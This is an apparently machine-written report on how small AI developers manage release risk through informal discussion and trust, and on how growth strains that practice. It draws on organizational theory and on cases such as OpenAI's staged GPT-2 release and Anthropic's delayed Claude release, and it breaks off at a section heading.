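# Informal, Trust-Based Safety Practice in Small AI Developers and What Growth Does to It

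## What informal safety practice is and who relies on it

Informal safety practice means managing risk through conversation, personal trust and shared norms rather than binding written procedures. Small AI developers often rely on it for decisions that could cause harm outside the company: which experiments to run, who gets access to an unfinished model, and above all the release decision (whether, when and to whom to make a model available). These companies tend to add written rules as they grow, but it is harder to find out how much of the informal practice still works by then.

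A hypothetical company of forty people has just finished training a language model. Two researchers spend a week trying to make it give dangerous help. It mostly refuses, but a chemist on the staff thinks a few of its answers on toxic compounds are a little too helpful. Nobody is responsible for deciding what should happen next. The chief executive asks in the company chat who has concerns, eight people talk for an hour and a half, and the chemist says she would accept a release if the model had a filter on that topic. An engineer offers to write one by Thursday. The head of research agrees, and the company releases the model on Friday.

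That may well have been a good decision. People listened to the chemist because they know how careful she is, and the engineer will write the filter properly because he sees her every day. But no one decided in advance how good an answer would be too good, no one had a veto, and a new head of research who arrives a year later will find no record of why Friday was acceptable.

### Trust and formalization

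*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other person to do a particular thing that matters, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not the truster can monitor or control that person. The chief executive in the example is vulnerable to the two researchers in this way. If they spent their week probing the wrong topics, the company releases something dangerous and the chief executive has no way to tell.

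Trust in this sense holds between particular people. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one identifiable truster and one identifiable person to be trusted, so an employee who "trusts the company" is using the word more loosely, and probably trusts the three or four people who run it. They also separate trust from cooperation. People can cooperate without trust when someone will punish a cheat, when nothing important is at stake, or when their motives happen to align. In a young AI company, that last case is easy to mistake for trust. When a delay would do the business little harm, a colleague who worries about misuse and one who worries about revenue will both agree to it, so nobody learns which of them would still agree if the harm were large.

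The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence. Someone who relies on another person without considering an alternative has confidence, while someone who sees the risk and goes ahead anyway has trust. By that test, much of what start-ups call trust is probably confidence. If forty people at a start-up rely on an engineer's filter, and it has never occurred to them that someone else might need to check it, they have not decided to trust him.

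Formalization means putting roles, rules and records in writing so that they hold whoever fills the post. In the imaginary company, it could be a single page naming who approves a release, which tests come first and what result stops it. Larger AI developers have longer versions, called safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. The management scholar William Ouchi studied a parts warehouse where a foreman had two kinds of authority (*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, 1979). The limits of his formal power were written down, and every worker knew them by heart. The rest of his authority came from the workers' respect for him, which was unwritten, so a successor would inherit only the formal power.

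Writing a practice down makes it easier to learn but also leaves some of it out. A newcomer can pick up a company's accounting system quickly, Ouchi observes, whereas a first-term US senator needs years to discover the Senate's traditions. But no set of accounts fully captures how well a department is doing.

### Markets, bureaucracies and clans

Ouchi asked how an organization gets people whose goals only partly overlap to work towards the same end. He found three mechanisms, and the company that owned the warehouse used all of them. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored those items needed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers. The purchasing department needed so few people because it used a market. It asked three or four manufacturers for a price, and competition between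 them replaced most of the checking. The warehouse ran as a bureaucracy, which needs many supervisors to watch the work, compare it with a rule and correct it.

The remaining mechanism is the clan, Ouchi's term for steering people through shared values and membership. A foreman's job is hard to supervise by rule, so a warehouse manager promotes workers who already care about the firm's aims, keeps them caring, and then needs to supervise them much less. Clan control requires more agreement than the alternatives do. A market works if everyone expects cheats to be punished. A bureaucracy also needs workers to accept that a superior may give orders and inspect the results. A clan needs both of these and a broad consensus on proper behaviour, which its members learn from stories and rituals because they have no prices or rulebooks to guide them.

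Which mechanism fits depends on whether managers understand how the work produces its result and whether they can measure that result. In a tin-can plant, managers understand the process perfectly, so they can monitor the steps without checking the cans. Nobody can write rules for being a good buyer at a fashion boutique, but managers can judge buyers by their sales and markdowns. Managers of a corporate research laboratory can't use either method, because no procedure reliably leads to a discovery and a discovery's value may take ten or even fifty years to show. They have to choose people very carefully and rely on the values those people bring.

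Release decisions closely resemble the laboratory case. No one has a list of steps that guarantees a safe model, and a release that led to no visible harm may have been safe or lucky. The resemblance is not exact, because tests for dangerous capabilities do measure something. As those tests improve, release decisions become more like the boutique case, and written rules become more feasible than they were for the first developers.

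Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, restates the theory in terms of how ambiguous individual performance is and how far people's goals diverge. Markets can work with divergent goals if performance is easy to judge. Bureaucracies can handle moderately high levels of both ambiguity and divergence. Clans work best when performance is very hard to judge and goals nearly coincide. Ouchi also gives what is probably the best argument for informal practice in a fast-moving field. Written rules cover routine cases and exceptions go up the hierarchy, so when almost everything is an exception, the people at the top cannot keep up. By contrast, someone who has thoroughly absorbed a tradition can work out from it what to do in a case nobody foresaw.

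Clans have serious weaknesses, and growth is relevant to all of them. Ouchi wrote in the 1979 paper that a clan "cannot cope with heterogeneity nor with turnover", which he thought made it almost unusable as the main form of control in modern organizations. Clans correct themselves slowly, so one whose members lose some of their commitment can drift far. A clan is also defenceless against opportunists, because close colleagues judge each other by small signals that would never stand up in an audit, leaving little evidence to confront a cheat with. Ouchi compared bureaucracy to a catfish, clumsy and ugly but able to live almost anywhere. Both papers are theory with illustrations, and neither tests whether clans fail at some size.

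### Why new firms start with so few rules

A new company has few rules partly because it has few settled jobs for rules to apply to. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made this point in a 1965 essay arguing that new organizations fail more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. *liability of newness* (Schoonhoven, 2025) sets out his reasons. Members have to invent and learn new roles, and negotiating those roles takes time and causes quarrels. The staff are mostly strangers, so trust starts low. The organization also has no settled ties with customers or suppliers. Later research on failure rates is mixed, and *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) notes studies in which the risk of closure rises with age, or rises and then falls. That dispute does not affect Stinchcombe's description of what a new organization lacks.

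The forty-person company has no release manager because the job does not exist yet. Schoonhoven warns that problems go unattended in new firms when people keep to their own idea of their duties. She recommends hiring people who take on whatever needs doing, as the engineer did with his filter. She also advises founders to copy their industry's standard routines, such as those for bookkeeping or customer service, instead of inventing their own. The first companies to release large language models could not do this for release decisions because no standard routine existed.

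Stinchcombe's and Ouchi's arguments together imply a difficulty for new firms. A firm without rules has to rely on shared values, but these take years to form, and a new firm is full of strangers. Founders mostly get round this by hiring people they have worked with before or by selecting hard for shared values. Anthropic's founders, for example, had been colleagues at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. Trust built before the firm existed covers only the people who share that past, so the sixtieth hire is still a stranger in Stinchcombe's sense, however well she gets on with everybody.

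Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, give some reason to doubt that imported trust is enough. They followed a nationally representative sample of American ventures from when the founders began organizing them, and found that only a few of the conditions present at founding lowered the risk of failure. What founders did afterwards, including setting up working routines, mattered much more. This result is only suggestive for safety, because the study measured survival and a reckless firm can survive for years.

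The best figures on how common informal control is come from outside AI. *The Company They Keep* (Burton, 2001) drew on interviews with founders from a sample of 173 young Silicon Valley technology firms, founded between 1982 and 1994, to identify their employment blueprints, meaning their models of why people stay, how to select them and how to control their work. Founders most often planned to control work through peers or company culture, ahead of professional norms, formal procedures and direct oversight by the founder. Only about 5% of the 154 firms Burton could classify fitted a fully bureaucratic model. None of these firms was deciding whether to release anything like a modern AI model, but founders who start an AI company with few formal rules are following a long-standing practice in the region.

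In AI developers this reliance on people takes the form of six safeguards:

- deciding risky questions by discussion
- knowing what colleagues are doing
- relying on a leader's word
- hiring people who share the founders' concern about risk
- speaking up without a formal channel
- the personal standing of safety staff with those in charge

### How small is small

This report defines a small developer as one with between ten and two hundred people. The upper limit is arbitrary, and companies can cross it very quickly, as the 2023 headcounts that Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* for OpenAI, Anthropic and the language model developer Cohere show.

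| Developer | Founded | Staff early in 2023 | Staff late in 2023 | Late-2023 staff who could have been there early in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 375 | 770 | at most 49% |
| Cohere | 2019 | 150 | 275 | at most 55% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 85 | 300 | at most 28% |

OpenAI was already past the limit when the year began, and the other two passed it within months of each other. The last column comes from simple division and assumes that nobody left, so the true shares were lower. At Anthropic, nearly three-quarters of the staff at the end of 2023 had arrived that year. If Ouchi is right, newcomers need several years to learn the traditions of this kind of organization.

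Figures for later years are less reliable. An unsigned web page, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, gives Anthropic 5,000 employees in 2026 without naming a source. The figure is usable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even that implies more than fiftyfold growth since the start of 2023. DeepMind is hard to place on the same scale because it has spent most of its existence inside a very large company with its own rules. Its founders started it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023.

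### What the evidence can and cannot support

There is little research on this subject, even for ordinary start-ups. *The Organizational Design of High-Tech Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Colombo, Rossi-Lamastra and Matassini) found only a "handful of studies" on hierarchy, delegation, specialization and formalization in young technology firms. For AI developers, the record consists mostly of memoirs, journalism, sworn testimony, company documents and a few surveys.

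People who write memoirs or parting essays know how events turned out and usually left for a reason, so they remember warnings better than uneventful days. Those who stayed have working relationships and often shares to protect. Reporters depend on whoever is willing to talk, and a small team's sensible discussions are not newsworthy. Witnesses under oath have a strong reason to tell the truth because they risk prosecution if they lie, but they answer only what the lawyers ask and may honestly fail to remember. Accounts from all these sources are hard to check because informal decisions are made in conversation and leave few documents.

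Company documents are seldom written for people studying safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, is written for investors, and securities law penalizes false statements in it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that, to sound like a normal business, the company played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a reader of the filing would underestimate the company's concern about risk, whereas people usually suspect companies of overstating such concern.

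Surveys and interviews can reach firms that nobody has written a book about, but they depend on memory. The founders in Burton's sample typically described their original plans in an hour's conversation, more than ten years after the founding for the oldest firms. A founder whose company turned out friendly and informal may well remember intending that, whether or not they did.

Some firms never enter the record. Yang and Aldrich point out that nearly all earlier studies of new organizations used registers of established firms, and so missed those that died while their founders were still setting them up. When they included these firms, they found a much higher early failure rate than previous research had suggested. Accounts of AI developers have a similar gap. Most of the detailed ones concern companies that became famous, and many come from people who left them. They leave out a team of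 thirty that handled risk well by talking and never grew, as well as one that handled it badly and folded before anyone noticed. Relying on people who left probably makes informal practice look worse than it was, while omitting the failures makes it look better, and there is currently no way to tell which effect is larger.

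## How small AI teams decide on risky work by discussion

When a small team decides by discussion, the people who know most about a piece of work talk it over until they agree or somebody senior decides. They don't set a threshold in advance for when to stop. Researchers have asked many small AI companies how they make such choices, but most of these companies build products such as diagnostic tools or shopping recommendations. Evidence about small developers of general-purpose models comes from a few well-known decisions, especially OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

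### Who decides in small AI firms, and what they skip

Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Twelve worked at start-ups, and the others worked at two listed companies, a small property firm, a city's data office and a venture capital firm. Individual engineers in these organizations generally had more say than engineers at large technology companies, but less money and weaker procedures for checking their work. Managers and their teams usually decided by intuition whether to use machine learning at all.

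Everyone interviewed thought good communication was critical, but their best practices for it were unwritten. The technology chief of a machine-learning consultancy tracked large changes to data and models through "informal discussions". Only the city office deliberately tried to document what it had learned, which Hopkins and Booth attributed to its being a public body. An engineer at one of the listed companies also described relying on "water cooler talk", so the habit is not limited to small firms.

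Teams often went ahead because they guessed that little could go wrong. At a diagnostics start-up with fewer than 15 staff, the chief operating officer called the model's blind spots low risk because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might disagree. Several interviewees also relied on a human user to catch the model's mistakes, although earlier research had found that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone.

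Nearly every organization worried about releasing a biased model, but none had an effective way to test for fairness. They relied heavily on testing hand-picked examples, which one interviewee called "weak but useful". Only four kept thorough records of model versions, and one of those could afford to only because Google had given it free cloud credit. A pet-care start-up knew that training the same model several times would produce different faults each time, but it could not afford to train several and pick the best, as a richer company would. Some of what looks like informality in small firms is a lack of money, which a written rule would not fix.

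For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 AI start-ups in early 2021 and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6%. The firms that replied had 36 employees on average, and 58% had written ethical principles for AI. To see whether firms acted on their principles, the researchers also asked what they had given up for them. They found that 23% of firms had turned down business because of their principles, 21% had stopped using some training data, and 7% had dismissed an employee.

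Those percentages include firms with no principles to act on. Of the 160 firms in the table, 93 had principles, and among those the shares are about 40%, 35% and 11%. More than half of the 93 had made at least one of these sacrifices, which is a respectable record for young companies short of money, if the answers are accurate. Firms that take ethics seriously were probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and the founders and executives who replied were describing their own conduct.

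About 75% of start-ups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. Yet once Bessen and colleagues controlled for other differences, having fewer than eleven employees made no detectable difference. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those with experience of complying with the EU's data protection law were 24 points more likely. This suggests that start-ups often write principles down more because a partner or regulator expects it than because a growing team feels the need. But the survey covered only one point in time, so firms with principles may also have found it easier to attract partners. A later, larger survey of AI start-ups, reported in Impink (2024), received 376 replies from 4,593 firms and found that almost the same share, 59%, had principles.

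Outsiders also influence what a team counts as good evidence. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at AI start-ups, many of whom wanted scientific rigour but had to impress investors and clients who could not judge it. One described making sure that reported accuracy was at least 90 per cent. If the model's three best guesses did not include the right answer often enough, the company could count its five best guesses instead, which raised the figure without changing the model. Another had trained on deliberately varied data and then looked worse than competitors who tested on easier material. But the paper also includes a founder who refused client requests that the company was not comfortable with, and who looked for investors willing to lose sales for the same reason. Both the flattering accuracy figure and the refusals came from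 a few people deciding what they found acceptable, and that way of deciding does not in itself favour refusal.

### What newer studies add

Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and the industry has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle issues like fairness, privacy and safety. In the earlier studies, the work usually depended on individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more dedicated jobs, standard procedures and routine documentation, which some employers include in performance targets.

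It is much less clear that small firms have changed in this way. Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large companies to get organizational support for such work, because they put survival and speed first. They cite six studies for the comparison, and the one they describe in detail dates from 2021. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies in the review, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. This gap matters more here than the limited evidence on start-ups, because it means that almost everything known about how AI teams decide comes from what team members said afterwards.

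*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) provides the closest recent view of small teams. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, six of them in organizations of about 50 people or fewer. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging by feel whether it was good enough. Only three could explain with any clarity what they did during such a check. Fifteen also brought in experts, such as lawyers to check legal answers, and 17 collected feedback from users. Only six documented their practices and shared them with colleagues.

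A vibe check can involve careful testing. The designer of a creative writing assistant, in an organization of fewer than five people, ran the same prompt for many fictional characters, read the replies as dialogue and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She still described the result as based on vibes. A researcher at an educational company wrote criteria based on what he liked and disliked in the outputs, but kept the final decision himself. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgement is a reasonable response to systems whose output varies between runs, and that companies should make it more systematic instead of replacing it.

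That argument is persuasive for product quality but weaker for rare and serious harm. A person who tries a system for an afternoon will notice that it is dull or clumsy but may never make the one request in ten thousand that gets a dangerous answer. The interviews also covered product evaluation in general rather than safety decisions in particular. Seven of the 19 participants worked in organizations of more than 500 people, so vibe checks may have more to do with the technology than with the size of the organization.

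Outsiders can learn little about safety practices from what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They gave the developers four weeks to submit corrections, but only four of the 30 had sent substantive comments by publication. Many of these developers are very large, and a lack of published information does not prove that a company did no testing. But if a small team discusses a risk and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a team that never discussed the risk.

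Small companies that train general-purpose models have said little about their safety procedures. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, said at its launch that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It said its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure, and it planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025, promised a high standard of safety and said it would share code and data to help outside researchers. Neither company said in its launch statement who would approve a release or what test result would prevent one.

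In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on introducing advanced AI to the world gradually. He may be right, but the change means that his company's most distinctive safety commitment, to release nothing before superintelligence, depended on his views at the time.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI employed about a hundred people when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. By repeatedly predicting the next word, the model could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the full model, because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its concerns included false news stories, spam and fake accounts.

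OpenAI's charter, published the year before, had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research the company published. The February announcement presented the decision as the company's own and did not attribute the concerns to any one person. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, was closely involved in the discussions about the release. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu later explained the reasoning to an outsider, who then said there had been far more internal debate than the announcement suggested. The public knows the decision and some of the reasons for it, but not the objections that colleagues raised or the replies to them.

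OpenAI had samples of the model's writing and could imagine how people might misuse such text, but it had little evidence that they would. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration, which hurt its reputation among researchers. Many of them accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check results from a model they did not have. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased with the decision, according to a retrospective from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, even if they doubted that this model was very risky.

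In May OpenAI changed its plan and announced that it would release the model in stages, each version larger than the last. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Version | Parameters | Release in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 124 million | February | A paper and the announcement |
| Medium | 355 million | May | Samples of model output and a basic detection tool |
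| Large | 774 million | August | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| Extra-large | 1,558 million | November | A stronger detection tool and an updated report |

Between releases, OpenAI consulted people outside the company. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, co-hosted a dinner on publication norms. OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the large model and the unreleased full one. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas tried to detect the model's writing. In its August update, OpenAI reported speaking to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI found these conversations awkward because they touched on proprietary systems and because it was often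 unclear whom to approach at another organization.

The partners' early results partly supported the original worry. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, as a real propagandist would, so the figure does not describe the model's average output. The available detectors were right in the low to mid-90s per cent of cases, but OpenAI thought a usable one might need to be right in 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine writing would flag 50,000 of a million genuine posts, while one with an error rate of 0.01% would flag 100.

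When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the staged release may have given people time to prepare. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, which is hard to rule out because the same project had found that detectors were unreliable. This kind of monitoring is much better at revealing a disaster than at showing that caution was unnecessary.

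OpenAI's August update also set out part of a rule for releasing the full model. The company planned to release it within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. It did not say which findings or how much malicious use would be enough, so nobody could have determined in November whether OpenAI had met its own conditions.

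The delay also depended on restraint by people outside OpenAI. The chip company NVIDIA had already trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the largest versions of a similar system called GROVER. These groups had no binding agreement to hold back, and any one of them could have made OpenAI's caution pointless by releasing a large model.

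### Connor Leahy's replication

Connor Leahy, a student working alone in Germany, nearly released his own copy of OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. He used free computing from a Google research programme and estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. In June 2019 he announced that he would release the copy on 1 July, defended the plan in an essay, and asked anyone who disagreed to write and convince him.

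According to CSET's short account, Leahy changed his mind after discussions with OpenAI and other researchers. His follow-up essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, describes separate conversations that affected him differently. Readers' comments weakened his confidence in some of his arguments, but many readers, perhaps most, supported the release. Clark, Radford and Wu then spent about an hour with him. He found them respectful and learned a good deal, especially from Clark, about possible dangers and how governments work, but at the end he was still not convinced that he should hold the model back.

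The conversation that changed Leahy's mind was with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI. The argument, which hardly depended on GPT-2, was that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers would need an accepted custom of delaying a release when a colleague raised a safety concern. Leahy still largely thought the concern about GPT-2 was mistaken, but the custom would not survive if people ignored it whenever they disagreed with a particular concern. He published his reversal six days after his first essay.

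A good argument changed Leahy's mind in under a week, though nobody had authority over him. But he gave up little, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the small version that OpenAI had already released. Publishing it could hardly have helped a spammer, and Leahy accepted that withholding it was largely symbolic. Some observers thought he had mainly responded to attention from people he admired. His hour with OpenAI counts against that explanation, since its staff had more prestige to offer than anyone and did not persuade him.

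Luck also played a large part. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had kept the plan private. A student who had written privately to OpenAI, or had just uploaded the files, would not have heard the argument that persuaded Leahy.

The argument did not settle Leahy's later choices either. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open versions of GPT-3. In 2021 it released models larger than the one he had withheld. He again defended his choice in public, arguing among other things that safety researchers needed access to such models and that others could build them anyway. The two positions can be consistent, because the balance of risks may have changed in two years. But anyone who had taken the 2019 reversal as a promise about future releases would have been wrong.

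### Anthropic's delayed release of Claude

Anthropic made a similar choice in 2022, when it had fewer than a hundred staff. In a March 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, the company said it had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began to release Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. According to a 2024 profile in *Time*, training finished in the summer of 2022, and Anthropic delayed the release because it wanted more internal safety testing and feared setting off a dangerous race.

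The difference of a few months is minor, since a company can finish a training run in spring and keep working on the model into summer. The difference in reasons matters more because each implies a different condition for release. If Anthropic held Claude back for testing, the delay should have ended when the test results were satisfactory. If it wanted to avoid a race, the delay lost its purpose once a competitor started one, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022, even if Claude had become no safer. Anthropic's remark about the narrowing gap fits the second reason better.

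Both reasons may well have been sincere, but people who agree to wait for different reasons may disagree about whether to keep waiting once circumstances change. The accounts come from the company and its people, and they omit who argued for an earlier release. Outsiders also can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a product that wasn't ready. Whatever the mix of motives, Anthropic did give up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot.

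### The dispute over what the GPT-2 decision meant

Discussion suited OpenAI's problem in 2019 because it let the company act on a worry it had no way to measure, consult people who understood propaganda or terrorism better than its engineers did, and move from withholding the model to releasing it in stages within three months. A badly chosen rule might have kept the wrong threshold in place for years.

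But a team does not always use what its members know. Hopkins and Booth interviewed the head of analytics at a property company, who described colleagues who had already made up their minds and dismissed data that contradicted their view. Resolving such disputes often took an outside mediator. Even a discussion that goes well leaves behind memories and perhaps a public statement, which people can interpret differently once the company has changed.

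In March 2025, six years after GPT-2, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which set out its current policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, learns from how people use it and improves the safeguards. The document explained that people at OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden leap. Anyone who expects a leap has to rehearse for it by treating today's weaker systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. On this reading, the company had been more careful than the model warranted because of a theory it has since abandoned.

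Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected publicly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He praised most of the document but said it got GPT-2 wrong. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, a practice it later called iterative deployment. Many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said that no part of the decision to release the model this way had rested on expecting a sudden leap.

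The documents from 2019 partly support both accounts. In its February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and argued that the AI community would eventually have to deal with publication norms. This sounds like practice for more dangerous models, as OpenAI now maintains. But in its August update, OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time, which suggests gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Brundage's description fits the months from May onward better, because OpenAI adopted the staged plan only then, after three months of criticism. His account of the motives is more convincing than OpenAI's, since he took part in the discussions and the published reasons fit a gradual view. He could be right about the motives even if the caution was excessive.

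Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Brundage was defending work he had helped to do, and a company that often releases models has reason to remember an old delay as a mistake. Minutes of the internal debate might settle who believed what, but not what the decision required of OpenAI afterwards, because nobody had written that down.

Brundage's argument was more about future releases than about history. He thought OpenAI's version shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". OpenAI had held GPT-2 back on much weaker evidence. A worried employee can cite the episode as a reason to wait if people remember it as a success, but a colleague who wants to release can cite it against her if they remember it as a false alarm.

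Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than the old ones. He also pointed out that learning from releases works best when each model differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's future systems. Nolan noticed that the 2025 document did not mention staged deployment. In August 2019, OpenAI had written that staged release was likely to become a key foundation of responsible publication in AI. Because this was a prediction and not a commitment, Brundage could accuse the company of misremembering its past but not of breaking a rule.

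## Knowing what colleagues are doing

OpenAI's staff could argue about GPT-2 in 2019 because they knew the company was preparing to publish it. Discussion works as a safeguard only if the people who might object hear of a plan in time to change it. In a small team this mostly happens by accident. People read the same chat channel, sit near each other and ask at lunch what everyone is working on.

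Suppose an engineer at the imaginary forty-person company wants to test whether the new model can write and send emails. On Monday he asks in the company chat for help with the mail server. The chemist reads his message, although it has nothing to do with her work, and asks who will receive the emails. He had meant to use the real customer list. By Tuesday he has set up dummy accounts instead.

The main advantage of overhearing is that it can catch risks that the person doing the work has not noticed. The engineer saw no risk in his plan, so a rule that staff must report risky tests would have missed it. The main disadvantage is that nobody can tell when overhearing has failed. If the chemist had been on holiday that Monday, the emails would have gone out, and the company would have had no sign that a check was missing.

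### Counting the links between people

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. When a group grows from 10 people to 1,000, its headcount grows 100-fold and the number of pairs grows 11,100-fold.

| Staff | Possible pairs | Chance that one particular colleague hears of a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 100% |
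| 150 | 11,175 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 14% |

Counting pairs of colleagues overstates the problem, because not every pair needs to be in touch. An accountant and a chip specialist may never have to speak, and one announcement can reach a thousand people. A single coordinator who keeps in touch with everyone else can connect a company of 1,000 with 999 links.

*A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* shows what would happen if people did have to maintain every pairwise relationship. It assumes that a team of N people produces μN^β, where μ and β describe how productive people are together, and that coordination uses up λN² of that output, roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. If β is below 2, net output peaks at N* = (μβ/2λ)^(1/(2 − β)) people. Larger groups would have lower net output, so large societies would split into separate groups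 of size N*. The paper calls this "obviously counterfactual" as a prediction about production.

The last column of the table is a better guide to safety. It assumes that five people know about a plan, that everyone in the company keeps up with thirty colleagues picked at random (or with everybody, if there are fewer than thirty), and that people who hear of the plan from the five don't pass it on. The figure of thirty is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. About 100 people outside the group of five would hear of the plan at a company of 150, and about 140 at a company of 1,000. As the company grows, more people hear of the plan, but they are less likely to include the chemist, who may be the only person able to see what is wrong.

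In real companies, people on the same team tend to know the same colleagues, so fewer outsiders hear of a plan than the random mixing in this sketch would imply. But news also gets passed along, and a sensible engineer looks for a chemist when a project obviously involves chemistry. Seeking out an expert helps least with plans like the email test, where the engineer doesn't know he needs advice.

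### Is there a size at which it stops working?

In the sketch, the chance of hearing falls gradually as the company grows. Popular management advice still often gives a definite limit, most famously 150. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He extrapolated from this pattern to estimate that humans can maintain about 150 stable relationships. The Swedish Tax Authority reorganized its offices to stay below that number. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, point out that this would be the right limit only if its employees had no family or friends outside work.

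Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer data and more than one statistical method. Their Bayesian models gave an average human group size of between 69 and 109 people, while another standard method gave 16 to 42. The 95% intervals were as wide as 4 to 520 for the Bayesian models and 2 to 336 for the other method. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports Dunbar's original interval as only 100 to 230. Lindenfors and colleagues concluded that "specifying any one number is futile". All these figures also estimate an average group size, not the largest group that people can manage.

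Supporters of the number can reply that it no longer depends on primate data. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists studies that counted people's contacts directly, using Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding guest lists and Facebook friends. The averages ranged from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. These counts are better evidence than an extrapolation from monkeys and apes, but a person can stay in contact with a colleague without knowing which experiments she is running.

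*Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* also cites the sizes of business organizations in support of 150. These sizes are harder to interpret because managers have heard of the number. If a manager capped an office at 150 because of Dunbar's work, it would look the same as a group that reached that size naturally.

Hamel and Zanini (2025) write in *Humanocracy, Updated and Expanded* that bureaucracy grows faster than the organization itself past a different threshold, "around two to three hundred employees". They give no data for the figure, and because they argue for much less bureaucracy, they have reason to make its growth sound inevitable. Even if they are right, a company may add managers and rules for reasons other than staff losing track of each other, such as the outside expectations that Bessen and colleagues' survey pointed to.

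Hamel and Zanini also describe Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care provider that has no middle managers, although its 10,000 nurses put it well past every proposed threshold. Its nurses can do their jobs safely without knowing what nurses in other towns are doing, but a team at an AI developer may be relying on a filter that another team has just removed. How much teams depend on each other probably matters at least as much as headcount. Founders have no good evidence for waiting until the 150th or 300th hire to worry about this.

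### Structural secrecy

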